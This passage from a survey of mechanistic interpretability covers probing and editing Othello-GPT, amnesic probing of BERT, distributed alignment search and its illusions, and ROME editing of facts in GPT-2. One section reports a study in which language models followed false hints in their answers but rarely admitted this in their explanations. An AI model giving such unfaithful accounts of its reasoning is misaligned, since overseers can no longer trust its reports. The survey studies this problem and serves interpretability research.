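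Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic traced individual additions through a Claude model and described parallel paths, one that estimates the size of the sum and one that works out its last digit. For 36 + 59, if the first path narrows the sum to between 90 and 98 and the second gives a last digit of 5, only 95 is possible.

Work from 2026 makes the three accounts look more compatible. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model calculates 6 + 8 = 14 with the machinery it uses for ordinary numbers, rather than rotating around a circle of twelve months, and later layers turn 14 into February. The circles in this machinery have periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, according to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026).

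The main evidence for this comes from patching activations between tasks. Because months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers share the mechanism, Feucht and colleagues could predict the result of moving activations between an ordinary sum and a question about months. The patching result is better evidence for an algorithm than the shape of the embeddings, which would have suggested a circle of twelve.

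All three descriptions could come from a set of circles like this. The circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 determine the last digit, and those with longer periods help to determine the size. This division resembles Lindsey and colleagues' two paths. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 would look like a heuristic when examined alone, but it could also be one of many neurons that together cover the circle with period 10. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* cites two papers, one by Nikankin and colleagues and one by Kantamneni and Tegmark, for the finding that language models represent numbers on several circles.

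This reconciliation is plausible, but comparing results from different models can't establish it, since Llama, GPT-J and Claude may add in different ways. The generality of the mechanism is also still in dispute. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* treats the shared circuit as a reason to trust Llama on new kinds of addition, provided that the model keeps using it. That proviso matters because finding the month six months after August only requires a sum of 14. The model's mistakes on larger numbers could provide a sharper test. If it misreads a circle with a long period, its answer should be wrong by a multiple of ten. If it is missing a heuristic, its mistakes should instead cluster on the inputs that heuristic would have covered.

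## Othello-GPT and the evidence for a represented board

Researchers who study addition mostly agree that networks place numbers on circles, but disagree about what the networks do next. For networks that play the board game Othello, researchers first disputed whether the networks represent the board at all. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of moves without showing it a board, then looked for a representation of the board in its activations.

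In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if the new disc traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's own discs. The trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves shows directly which squares are occupied, but working out each disc's colour requires following the captures.

Othello-GPT has eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can move (the other four start occupied). Li and colleagues trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves, so it learned which moves are legal rather than which are good. Its top prediction on new games was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. To test whether the model had memorised games, they chose one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it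 from the training data, and trained the model again. The error rate was still only 0.02%.

### Reading the board and editing it

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. They used linear probes and nonlinear ones (small two-layer networks), and trained the same probes on a network with random weights as a control. These are the error rates at the best layer:

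| | Untrained network | Othello-GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear probe | 25.4% | 1.7% |

Always guessing "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. The probes do better than that even on the untrained network, because random weights preserve some information about the moves. The comparison with the untrained network matters most for the nonlinear probe, which might have been powerful enough to work out the board from the moves by itself. If so, it should have done well on the untrained network too, but it didn't. Training must therefore have made the board much easier to read, though the probe could still be finishing a calculation that the network had only partly done.

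To find out whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues edited it. They chose one square, such as a white disc that they wanted to turn black, and adjusted the activation $x$ in small steps until the probe reported the new board $B'$:

$$x' = x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x},$$

where $p$ is the probe, $\mathcal{L}$ is its error relative to $B'$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. They repeated the edit at each later layer, since those layers also receive information about the original board.

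Suppose a row starts with an empty square, a white disc and a black disc. Black can play on the empty square and trap the white disc. If an edit turns the white disc black, that line no longer makes the move legal. For each edited position, Li and colleagues took the network's top $N$ predictions, where $N$ is the number of legal moves on the new board, and counted the illegal moves included plus the legal moves missed. The average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they scored the unedited predictions against the new board. Each illegal move in the top $N$ displaces a legal one, so a position with any errors has at least two, and at most 6% of the edited positions can have had any.

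They also tested boards that no legal game can reach, where the network's predictions averaged 0.06 errors after the edit, compared with 2.59 without it. This is especially good evidence because the network can't have learned which moves usually follow such a board. The result also meets Harding's condition that a representation can be wrong, because the network predicts moves that are legal on the false board.

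### Mine and theirs

Because the linear probes did poorly, Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board was essentially nonlinear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that this conclusion depended on how the discs were labelled. They relabelled each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. A linear probe trained on these labels reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75.0% for one trained on colours.

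A little algebra explains the difference. For an occupied square, let $m$ be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let $t$ be 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. If we write black as 1 and white as −1, the colour is

$$c = m\,t.$$

Suppose the network stores $m$ and $t$ along separate directions. A linear probe can compute only weighted sums of them, and when all four combinations are equally common, no weighted sum predicts the product of $m$ and $t$ better than chance. A nonlinear probe can compute the product. About 53% of squares are empty, so a probe that identified every empty square and assigned colours to the rest at random would be roughly 76% accurate. The best linear colour probes in the two papers were 75% and 80% accurate, which suggests that they detected little besides which squares were empty.

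The relative labels suit the task because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players once the discs are labeled "mine" and "yours". Some attention heads also attend only to the current player's moves, and others only to the opponent's.

Nanda and colleagues conclude that researchers should be wary of projecting their preconceptions onto a model. They imagine a model of physics with a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. We could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law of gravitation. Similarly, networks that multiply modulo a prime looked disorganised until researchers arranged the numbers by exponent. A linear probe may therefore fail only because the researcher chose the wrong variable.

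The new labels also made editing simpler. Instead of repeatedly adjusting the activations, Nanda and colleagues added a single vector at each layer, a form of steering. Flipping a disc this way gave an average of 0.10 errors, and erasing one with the "empty" direction gave 0.02, compared with averages of about 2.7 without an edit.

Nanda and colleagues used the model's weights to find where the "empty" direction comes from. They calculated what the first layer's attention heads write when they attend to a move, and compared it with the probe's "empty" direction for that square. The average cosine similarity was −0.862, so the heads write nearly the opposite of "empty" once someone has played there.

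However, the network doesn't rely only on the full board to find legal moves. From around the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues could increasingly read the correct moves from an earlier layer than they could read the correct board. This still happened when they required only 90% of the squares to be correct, or just the squares that made the moves legal. Late in the game, an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so a shortcut may be enough. Edits to the board still worked in the second half of games, with 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without an edit. The network apparently uses the board alongside other methods, so these edits don't show that the board is necessary for every prediction.

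### From decodable to used

The Othello experiments support a series of increasingly specific claims, each of which needs a further test:

| Claim | Test | Remaining alternative |
|---|---|---|
| The board is decodable | A probe does much better than on an untrained network | The model ignores the information |
| The model uses the information | Removing or editing it changes the output | The edit disturbed something else |
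| The model uses it as a board | The output follows the rules for the edited board, and comparable edits unrelated to the board do not have this effect | The edit changed a variable closely tied to the board |

Amnesic probing is a direct way to test whether a model uses decodable information. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced it in *Amnesic Probing* (2020), where they studied BERT, a language model that predicts words from the context on both sides. To remove a property such as part of speech from BERT's activations, they trained a linear classifier to predict it, deleted the directions the classifier used, and trained another classifier on what was left. They repeated this until the classifiers did no better than always guessing the most common label, then measured how well BERT could still predict words.

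Deleting directions can do damage whatever they contain, so they also deleted the same number of random directions. These are the results for BERT's final layer, where it normally predicts the word correctly about 94% of the time:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
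| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech (45 classes) | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

The first row shows the gap between decoding and use most clearly. A probe can tell fairly well where phrases start (always guessing the more common answer would score 59.3%), but removing this information doesn't hurt BERT's predictions. Across the properties, Elazar and colleagues found no significant correlation between how well a probe did and how much removing the property affected BERT's predictions.

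The paper concludes that BERT uses dependency information, but the evidence for this is weak. The method removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random ones was almost as harmful. When BERT had to predict a hidden word from context alone, accuracy fell to 4.67% with either removal.

The result for the 12 parts of speech is much better. Accuracy recovered when Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct labels and retrained its output step so that the labels could replace the removed information. BERT also made the mistakes one would expect without part-of-speech information. In the hidden-word test, for example, it replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say". This is some evidence that BERT uses the information *as* part of speech.

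Null results are harder to interpret. BERT may use information about where phrases start only in its earlier layers, and Elazar and colleagues did find a small effect in the middle layers when they hid the word. The method also removes only linear information. If a researcher applied it to Othello-GPT's occupied squares with black and white as the labels, linear classifiers would find little to remove and the predictions would hardly change. She might wrongly conclude that the network does not use information about who owns each disc.

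### Controls matched to the variable

A random direction is a weak control for a direction fitted to data. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, proposes a stricter standard and tests it on language models that explain their own answers. Each question came with a one-sentence false hint that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, the hint raised the rate of that answer by 64 to 68 percentage points, but the explanations rarely mentioned the hint. Eftekharizadeh asked whether the computation that produces the explanation nevertheless uses it.

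The standard compares the effect of an intervention on a variable $C$ with the effect of a matched control that does not carry $C$'s identity:

$$\text{specificity} = \Delta(I_C) - \Delta(I_0).$$

Here $\Delta$ is the change in the output, $I_C$ is the intervention on $C$, and $I_0$ is the control. The choice of control depends on the evidence:

- If a few components account for most of an effect, the control is another set from the same layers with similar general importance.
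- If patching an activation that carries the hint changes the explanation, the control is an activation that carries a different hint or none.
- If a researcher finds a direction that predicts the hint, the control is a direction fitted in the same way after shuffling the labels.

In one model, the fitted direction predicted the hint with $R^2 = 0.95$, and intervening on it had a larger effect than intervening on a random direction with matched geometry. But a direction fitted to shuffled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. Most of the effect may therefore have had nothing to do with which option the hint named, and comparing against only the random direction would not have revealed this. Eftekharizadeh also recommends checking how much each intervention changes the activations, since two directions of the same length can produce edits of different sizes.

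None of the positive results in the three main models passed its control. A fourth model passed one test, but the edits differed in size, and changing the hint also changed whether the hint agreed with the model's answer. Eftekharizadeh concludes from a failed control only that use of the hint is "not established". This is right, because the model might use the hint by a route that nobody tested.

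Both Othello papers compare their edits only with making no edit, which falls short of this standard. Their scoring still helps rule out much of what a matched control would. A general disturbance could easily change the network's predictions, but it would be very unlikely to produce the complete set of legal moves for one particular altered board in case after case.

### Is it a world model?

Mechanistic Validity grades the Othello result "causally suggestive" and objects that "world model" implies more than "linearly decodable". The edits show more than linear decodability, but the objection is fair because "world model" could mean that the network works out the board by general rules, or that it would rely on the board when learning something new. The edits test neither claim.

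In 2024, a team that traced how Othello-GPT computes the board concluded that it probably uses a collection of local heuristics. For example, when A4 has just been played and B4 and C4 are occupied, one neuron pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers have to correct it. Other neurons respond to specific lines of discs that make a given move legal. Neurons in three of the layers identify about three quarters of the 1,036 such patterns almost perfectly. The team could not rule out that the network also has a single compact algorithm.

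This finding is compatible with a represented board, since the heuristics describe how the network computes one. It counts against a simple algorithm, but perhaps less than it seems. A person would update the board after each move, but Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need as many layers as there are moves to do the same. Othello-GPT has eight layers for up to 60 moves, so it has to compute much of the board in parallel. Even a program that applied one short rule to every square at once would look like many separate local checks. As with the heuristics for arithmetic, describing single neurons doesn't settle whether a simpler rule generates them all.

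In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeat the Othello work with seven language models, including T5, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and argue that the results support the world model hypothesis. They report up to 99% accuracy in recovering the board without supervision, and find that the models learn similar board features. The board representation is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to one network, but these results don't show how the models compute the board or whether they would use it for anything else.

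Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test the other meaning of the label. They argue that a network with a world model should draw on it when it learns a new task from a few examples. They gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned networks on 100 labelled move lists, and looked at the answers $\hat m(x)$ to new lists. Over 100 such datasets, they measured

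$$R = \Pr(\hat m(x) = \hat m(x') \mid \text{same board}),$$
$$D = \Pr(\hat m(x) \neq \hat m(x') \mid \text{different boards}),$$

and rescaled both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A network that relies on the board should treat two move orders alike if they lead to the same position. These are some of the scores, with "trained" meaning that the network had first learned to predict Othello moves:

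| | $R$, untrained | $R$, trained | $D$, untrained | $D$, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Recurrent network | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |

Training on Othello did not improve the transformer's results on either measure. Vafa and colleagues found that the networks tended to confuse different boards that have the same legal moves. When they fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, it often got squares wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. They conclude that the networks recover only enough of the board to predict which moves are legal next.

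There are reasons to be cautious about the scores. The untrained transformer did better than every trained network on both measures, though it had learned nothing about Othello, so the scores must depend on more than what a network has learned about the game. $D$ is also a harsh test of a network that stores each square separately. If such a network learns the new labels as a weighted sum of squares, it will usually give the same answer for two boards that differ in one square, even if it represents both boards perfectly.

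That explanation doesn't work for $R$, because a network that relied only on the board would score 1 however it stored the squares. But activations can hold the order of the moves as well as the board, and a network fine-tuned on 100 examples may learn to use either. Predicting random labels is also an unnatural task. Vafa and colleagues partly address this by testing more natural tasks, such as predicting which player has more discs, and report that networks with better scores also learned these tasks better.

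Vafa and colleagues also object that probes can't tell which of several decodable variables a network uses. This is a good objection to probes alone, but not to the edits, which changed the moves in the way the rules require. They also trained a different, larger transformer, and in one place they put its rate of legal moves at about 90%, well below Othello-GPT's. A more direct test would be to fine-tune Othello-GPT to predict which player has more discs, then flip one disc in its represented board along the "mine" direction in a close position. If the answer changed, the network would be using the same represented board for a task it had not learned from the move lists.

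## Finding a variable in a subspace of activations

In the Othello work, researchers found a direction with a probe and then checked whether edits along it changed the network's moves. Researchers can also search for a direction by its effect on the output. They write a program they think the network follows, swap one of the program's variables between two inputs, and look for a part of the activations that has the same effect when swapped. This approach, called causal abstraction, tests a whole hypothesis, because the program has to predict the network's output after every swap. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025) calls the strategy "what-then-where", because researchers first decide on an algorithm and then look for where the network keeps its variables.

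### Counting the swaps that match

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the test with a program that reads two truth values, stores them as $V_1$ and $V_2$, and outputs true if both are true. Their network for the same task has two neurons:

$$h_1 = x_1\cos 20^\circ - x_2\sin 20^\circ, \qquad h_2 = x_1\sin 20^\circ + x_2\cos 20^\circ.$$

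Each input $x$ is 1 for true and 0 for false, and the network outputs true if $h_1 + h_2$ is more than 1.8. It gives the right output for all four combinations of inputs.

Suppose a researcher guesses that $h_1$ holds $V_1$. She takes (false, true) as the base input and (true, true) as the source. If she copies $V_1$ from source to base in the program, both variables are true, so the program outputs true. If she copies $h_1$ from source to base in the network, $h_1$ rises from −0.34 to 0.60 while $h_2$ stays at 0.94. The sum is 1.54, so the network outputs false, and her guess is wrong.

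Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps on which the network and the program agree:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\text{number of (base, source) pairs with the same output after the swap}}{\text{number of (base, source) pairs}}.$$

The network agrees with the program on the other 15 of the 16 pairs, so the wrong guess has an IIA of 94%. An IIA score means little without a baseline, and the baseline here is high. A network that always output false would score 75%, because the program outputs false after 12 of the 16 swaps.

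The program is right here, but the location is wrong because the network spreads $V_1$ over both neurons. Rotating $(h_1, h_2)$ by −20° gives two new coordinates that equal $x_1$ and $x_2$ exactly. If the researcher swaps the first coordinate and rotates back, the sum is 1.88 and the network outputs true. With this alignment, all 16 swaps match.

### Learning the rotation

In a trained network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that Geiger and colleagues introduced, learns it. The researcher chooses a program, a place in the network, and a number $k$ of dimensions for the variable. She then follows these steps:

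1. Run the network on a base and a source input and save the activations $h_b$ and $h_s$.
2. Multiply both by an orthogonal matrix $R$, which rotates the space (and may reflect it) without changing lengths or angles.
3. Replace the first $k$ coordinates of the rotated base with those of the rotated source, and rotate back:

$$h' = R^{-1}\big(m \circ R h_s + (1-m)\circ R h_b\big),$$

   where $m$ is 1 for the first $k$ coordinates and 0 for the others, and $\circ$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate.

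4. Let the network finish its run from $h'$, and compare its output with the program's output after the same swap.
5. Adjust $R$ by gradient descent so that the two outputs agree more often, and repeat with other pairs. The network's own weights stay fixed.

Geiger and colleagues tried this on a small three-layer network that takes four objects as input and outputs whether $(w = x) = (y = z)$. For example, the answer is true for AABB and ABCD but false for ABCC. One candidate program computes whether $w = x$ and whether $y = z$, then compares the results. In the first layer, DAS found an alignment with 100% IIA for this program, while a brute-force search over groups of whole neurons reached only 60%. Another program stores only the identity of $w$ before doing everything else in one step. It gives identical answers, so testing ordinary outputs could not distinguish it from the first program,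 but its IIA was about 50%, which is chance.

A perfect IIA does not establish which variable a subspace stores. Geiger and colleagues also studied a version of BERT that predicts whether a sentence still follows when one word changes, as when "taxi" becomes "car". They found a subspace with 100% IIA for a variable that records whether the first word entails the second. But within that subspace they also found the identity of a single word, with 98% IIA. The subspace held the two words rather than the relation between them. Swapping both words also swaps their relation, so the original test would give the same result in either case. The same check on the equality network gave an IIA of 51%, which supports the claim that this network stores the relation itself.

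### Judging prices

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, took the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. (They are not the Wu and colleagues who studied group operations.) Each prompt tells the model to say yes only if an item costs between two given amounts, and then states a price. Alpaca answers correctly 85% of the time. The team extended DAS so that it also learns how many dimensions each variable needs, and tested four programs that would all solve the task perfectly:

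| Program | What the swap transfers | IIA with a random rotation | Best IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the price is above the lower bound | About 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Left and right boundary | The above, and whether it is below the upper bound | About 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Midpoint distance | The midpoint of the two bounds | About 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Bracket identity | Both bounds | About 0.60 | 0.72 |

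A swap can be a demanding test because the predicted output can differ from the right answer to both prompts. Suppose the base prompt has bounds of $2 and $7 and a price of $1, and the source prompt has bounds of $2 and $6 and a price of $9. The right answer to both is no. If the researcher transfers the value of "above the lower bound" from source to base, the left-boundary program combines it with the fact that the base price is below $7 and outputs yes. A swap that just carried over the source's answer would give no.

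The first two programs did much better than the others, and they are compatible. The left-boundary program makes the comparison with the upper bound in its final step, while the other program has a separate variable for that comparison. Where the search succeeded, each variable took up only 5% to 10% of the activation space.

The scores in the table are the best across many layers and positions and three training runs, so they are somewhat inflated. The transfer tests are better evidence. Wu and colleagues learned a rotation on prompts with the bounds $5.49 and $8.49, then kept it fixed and changed the bounds to $2.51 and $5.51. The IIA was 0.94 before the change and 0.95 after. When they added irrelevant text to the prompts, or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No", the IIA was still 0.83.

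They also ran the search on the first layer of an untrained model of the same design. The scores ranged from 0% to 69%, while always giving the most common answer would score 66%. The untrained model's alignment fell to 0% on every transfer test. Lin and Liu (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that studies like this one assume, without saying so, that the gradient search finds genuine alignments rather than statistical artefacts. That criticism is fair, but these controls do test the assumption.

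The evidence therefore supports the claim that, as part of its algorithm, Alpaca computes whether the price is above the lower bound, stores the result in a small subspace, and uses it to answer. It doesn't show how Alpaca compares two decimal numbers, because every program in the table treats such a comparison as a single step. The low scores also don't rule out the other two programs. Wu and colleagues note that the search could miss a variable that the network stores in a highly nonlinear way, and that they could test only the programs they thought of.

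### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and others proposed in 2022, also tests a whole hypothesis by replacing activations, but it mostly makes replacements that should *not* matter. Suppose the hypothesis is that a certain activation in Alpaca affects the answer only through whether the price is above the lower bound. The researcher replaces the activation with one from a random prompt that has the same answer to whether the price is above the bound. She does this throughout the network, and where the hypothesis treats an activation as irrelevant, she takes the replacement from any prompt. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform as well as before.

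An interchange intervention can fail because changing the variable has the wrong effect. Causal scrubbing fails when something the hypothesis left out matters, which makes it closer to a faithfulness test with carefully chosen resample ablation. It also involves no search, since the researcher has to specify which activations correspond to which parts of the hypothesis. Its main weakness is that a vague hypothesis passes easily. A hypothesis that every detail of every activation matters allows no replacements, so it passes automatically.

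### A direction that works for the wrong reason

DAS selects a subspace by its effect on the output, but swapping a subspace can change behaviour by activating a parallel pathway instead of by controlling the feature in question. Makelov, Lange, Geiger and Nanda described this problem in 2023 in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) summarise it this way in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. It can happen when a direction combines an idle part, which varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and a dormant part, which would affect the output if it changed but normally stays constant.

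Two dimensions are enough to show how it works. Let the input $x$ be 1 or −1, and let one layer hold the activation $h = (x, 0)$. Later layers ignore the first number and read the second. The network gets its answer by another route that bypasses this layer, so its output is

$$y = x + 2h_2.$$

In ordinary runs, $h_2$ is always 0, so the layer contributes nothing and $y = x$. With a base input of −1 and a source input of 1, swapping the first number, the second, or the whole activation has no effect, because nothing uses the first number and the second is 0 in both runs.

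But now swap only the component along the diagonal, $v = (1,1)/\sqrt2$:

$$h' = h_b + (v\cdot h_s - v\cdot h_b)\,v = (-1,0) + (1,1) = (0,1).$$

The output becomes −1 + 2 = 1, the same as the source's output. The reverse swap works too, so $v$ has an IIA of 100% for a variable that the network never takes from this layer. This happens because swapping along $v$ turns a difference in the idle number into a change in the dormant number, moving it away from 0.

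A gradient search would find such a direction easily. For a direction at an angle $\theta$ to the first axis, the swap sets $h_2$ to $\sin 2\theta$, and the output changes sign when $\sin 2\theta$ is more than one half. Every angle between 15° and 75°, a third of all directions in the plane, therefore gets a perfect score if we count only the sign of the output. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as including a leftover subspace for activity that does not affect behaviour, so DAS could put the idle number there. But the training objective does not reward it for doing so once the diagonal scores 100%.

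A direction can have an idle part even when the network gets its answer from the layer. Suppose a second network's layer holds $(x, x)$ and its output is $h_2$. Swapping along the diagonal works here too, and half of the diagonal is again idle. To tell the two networks apart, the researcher can remove the idle part and swap along $(0, 1)$ alone. The effect remains in the second network and disappears in the first. Another warning sign is that swapping one direction has a larger effect than swapping the whole activation.

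Wu, Geiger and others published a reply in 2024, so Geiger is an author on both sides of the exchange. Sutter and colleagues summarise the reply as arguing that the illusions may be artefacts of particular ways of evaluating a subspace rather than fundamental flaws, and that they depend on the definition of causality. In the example, the activation's component along $v$ varies with $x$, and swapping it controls the output, so it is a cause under one reasonable definition. But the ordinary output never depended on that component, so under another definition it is not a cause. Ablating a head that has a backup raised a similar question.

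Which definition matters depends on the claim. Someone who only wants to control the model can use $v$, at least on these inputs, but it would be wrong to say that the network represents $x$ in this layer and uses it to produce the answer. That claim needs the extra assumption that patching does not activate dormant parallel circuits. Lin and Liu call this assumption pathway exclusivity, and a high IIA does not show that it holds.

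### When any map is allowed

DAS uses a rotation, so it assumes that the network stores each variable in a linear subspace. The definition of causal abstraction does not require this. A researcher could replace $R$ with any invertible function $\phi$, swap coordinates of $\phi(h)$ and then apply $\phi^{-1}$. Sutter and colleagues prove that with this freedom, every program fits every network that meets five conditions:

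- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
- Different inputs always give different activations, at every layer.
- From every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the program's variables, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

These conditions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost surely meet the second one, ignoring rounding. The third can fail in theory, but they cite evidence that language models can usually produce every token. The last condition is needed because the program must also match the network when nothing is swapped.

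The proof builds a lookup table into the map $\phi$. Suppose we number the prompts, with 17 as the base and 42 as the source. Since different prompts have different activations, $\phi$ can turn each activation into coordinates that all identify the prompt. In two dimensions, these might be (17, 17) and (42, 42). Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (42, 17), which no single prompt produces. We can therefore define $\phi$ so that its inverse sends (42, 17) to an unused activation that makes the network give the output the program requires for that pair. We can do the same for every other pair, because there are far more real-valued activations than prompts.

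To get a perfect score, the network only has to contain the input and be able to produce every answer. The map performs the program's computation, so we learn nothing from that score about how the network computes the answers.

Such a map might exist but be impossible to learn from data, so Sutter and colleagues also trained reversible neural networks as maps and repeated the equality experiment. With a rotation, IIA fell sharply in the third layer, as Geiger and colleagues had found. With a nonlinear map, IIA was close to perfect in every layer, so it no longer gave evidence of where the network held the variables. The most complex maps achieved over 80% IIA even on an untrained network.

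They then tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the indirect-object task. Their program has one variable, which records whether the two names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. The nonlinear maps reached 100% IIA on untrained models of every size. After training, the program could still be aligned, though less well, with the two smallest models, which never learn the task.

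In practice, the equality program that stores only the identity of $w$ stayed at about 50% even with nonlinear maps. Further experiments suggested that the network's activations contained that identity but the maps were too small to use it. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that one of a given size can be learned.

### Restricting the map and testing it elsewhere

The simplest answer is to allow only linear maps. Results from the largest Pythia model partly support this. An eight-layer nonlinear map scored nearly 100% throughout the model's training, even before the model could do the task, while the linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they cannot formally justify preferring the linear map. They also note that its score sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, which may mean even a linear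 map can learn some of the task.

A linear map can also miss variables, as linear probes missed the disc colours in Othello-GPT. A high score with a linear map is weaker evidence for a representational claim than Mechanistic Validity argues. The paper's reason is that the restriction to linear maps gives evidence about how the network stores the variable, but the diagonal in the two-dimensional example is also linear.

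Another answer is to test whether the alignment generalises, since a lookup table should fail on inputs it has not stored. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, its IIA was low. The choice of new inputs matters, because the same kind of map had done well on unseen sentences that shared names with the training data. The alignment in the Alpaca study passed harder tests of this sort, in which the price bounds, the surrounding text and the answer words changed.

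Researchers who study probes never agreed on how powerful a probe should be, but some of their methods also apply to the search for a subspace. A researcher can run that search on an untrained network, or report how IIA changes as the map becomes more complex instead of one score for one map.

The position paper *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes using linguistic theory to restrict the maps. Its candidate variables include phonological rules and syntactic dependencies, which linguists have independent reasons to believe in. This would discourage researchers from trying arbitrary programs until one fits. But a lookup table can match a well-motivated program as easily as an arbitrary one, so the theory would have to limit the form of the map as well as the choice of variables.

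None of these restrictions would rule out the misleading diagonal. It is linear, works on every input the network can receive, and uses the simplest map after the neurons themselves. An untrained network might show nothing similar. To detect the problem, the researcher has to remove the idle part of the direction, or swap the whole activation and see that this has no effect.

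## Editing facts and steering behaviour

Swapping along the misleading diagonal controls a network's output without showing how the network normally produces it. Two popular interventions on language models raise the same problem. Fact editing rewrites a fact in the model's weights, and steering adds a vector to its activations to change its tone or opinions. Both often work, and researchers have cited their success as evidence of where a model stores a fact or represents a trait.

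### Tracing a fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, a form of denoising. The clean and corrupted runs use the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", but the corrupted run adds random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which usually stops the model from predicting "Seattle". The researcher then restores the clean activation at one token and layer and measures how much the probability of "Seattle" rises.

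Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, on the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

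They also restored activations while keeping the MLP outputs for the subject's last token at their noisy values. Restoring the lowest layers then had little effect, so those layers must act through the MLP blocks above them. Holding attention fixed instead did not cause this loss of effect.

From these results, they proposed that MLP blocks in the middle layers take in a representation of the subject and output facts about it, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt. Tracing partly supports this by showing that the blocks' outputs carry information that helps recover the answer. It doesn't show that the blocks' weights store the fact. In the Nobel example, restoring one neuron brought back the whole behaviour, although the neuron depended on a head in an earlier layer.

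### Writing a new fact into the weights

To test the storage claim, Meng and colleagues developed an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the second weight matrix $W$ of an MLP block as a memory. The neurons' activations form a key $k$, and the memory returns the value $Wk$. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME

- finds the key $k_*$ that "Space Needle" produces, averaged over texts with different openings;
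- searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" when the block outputs it, while changing the model's completions of "Space Needle is a" as little as possible;
- changes the matrix so that $k_*$ now returns $v_*$:

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}.$$

Here $C$ summarises the keys that ordinary text produces. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ cancels the denominator and gives $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the output shifts in proportion to $k_*^\top C^{-1}k$, which is close to zero if the keys have little in common. The edit can therefore change one subject with little effect on most others.

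Meng and colleagues inserted 7,500 false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. The new answer became more probable than the old one on essentially all the edited prompts and on 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects that share the old answer, such as other places in Seattle, the old answer was still more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Fine-tuning one layer instead reduced that figure to 40.4%. The model also wrote text consistent with the edits. For example, after an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, it wrote that he had invented the first vaccine.

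However, each edit works in only one direction. Editing the model to say that the Space Needle is in Paris doesn't change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", so changing both statements takes two edits. The edited block therefore holds at most an association from the subject to its location, not the whole fact.

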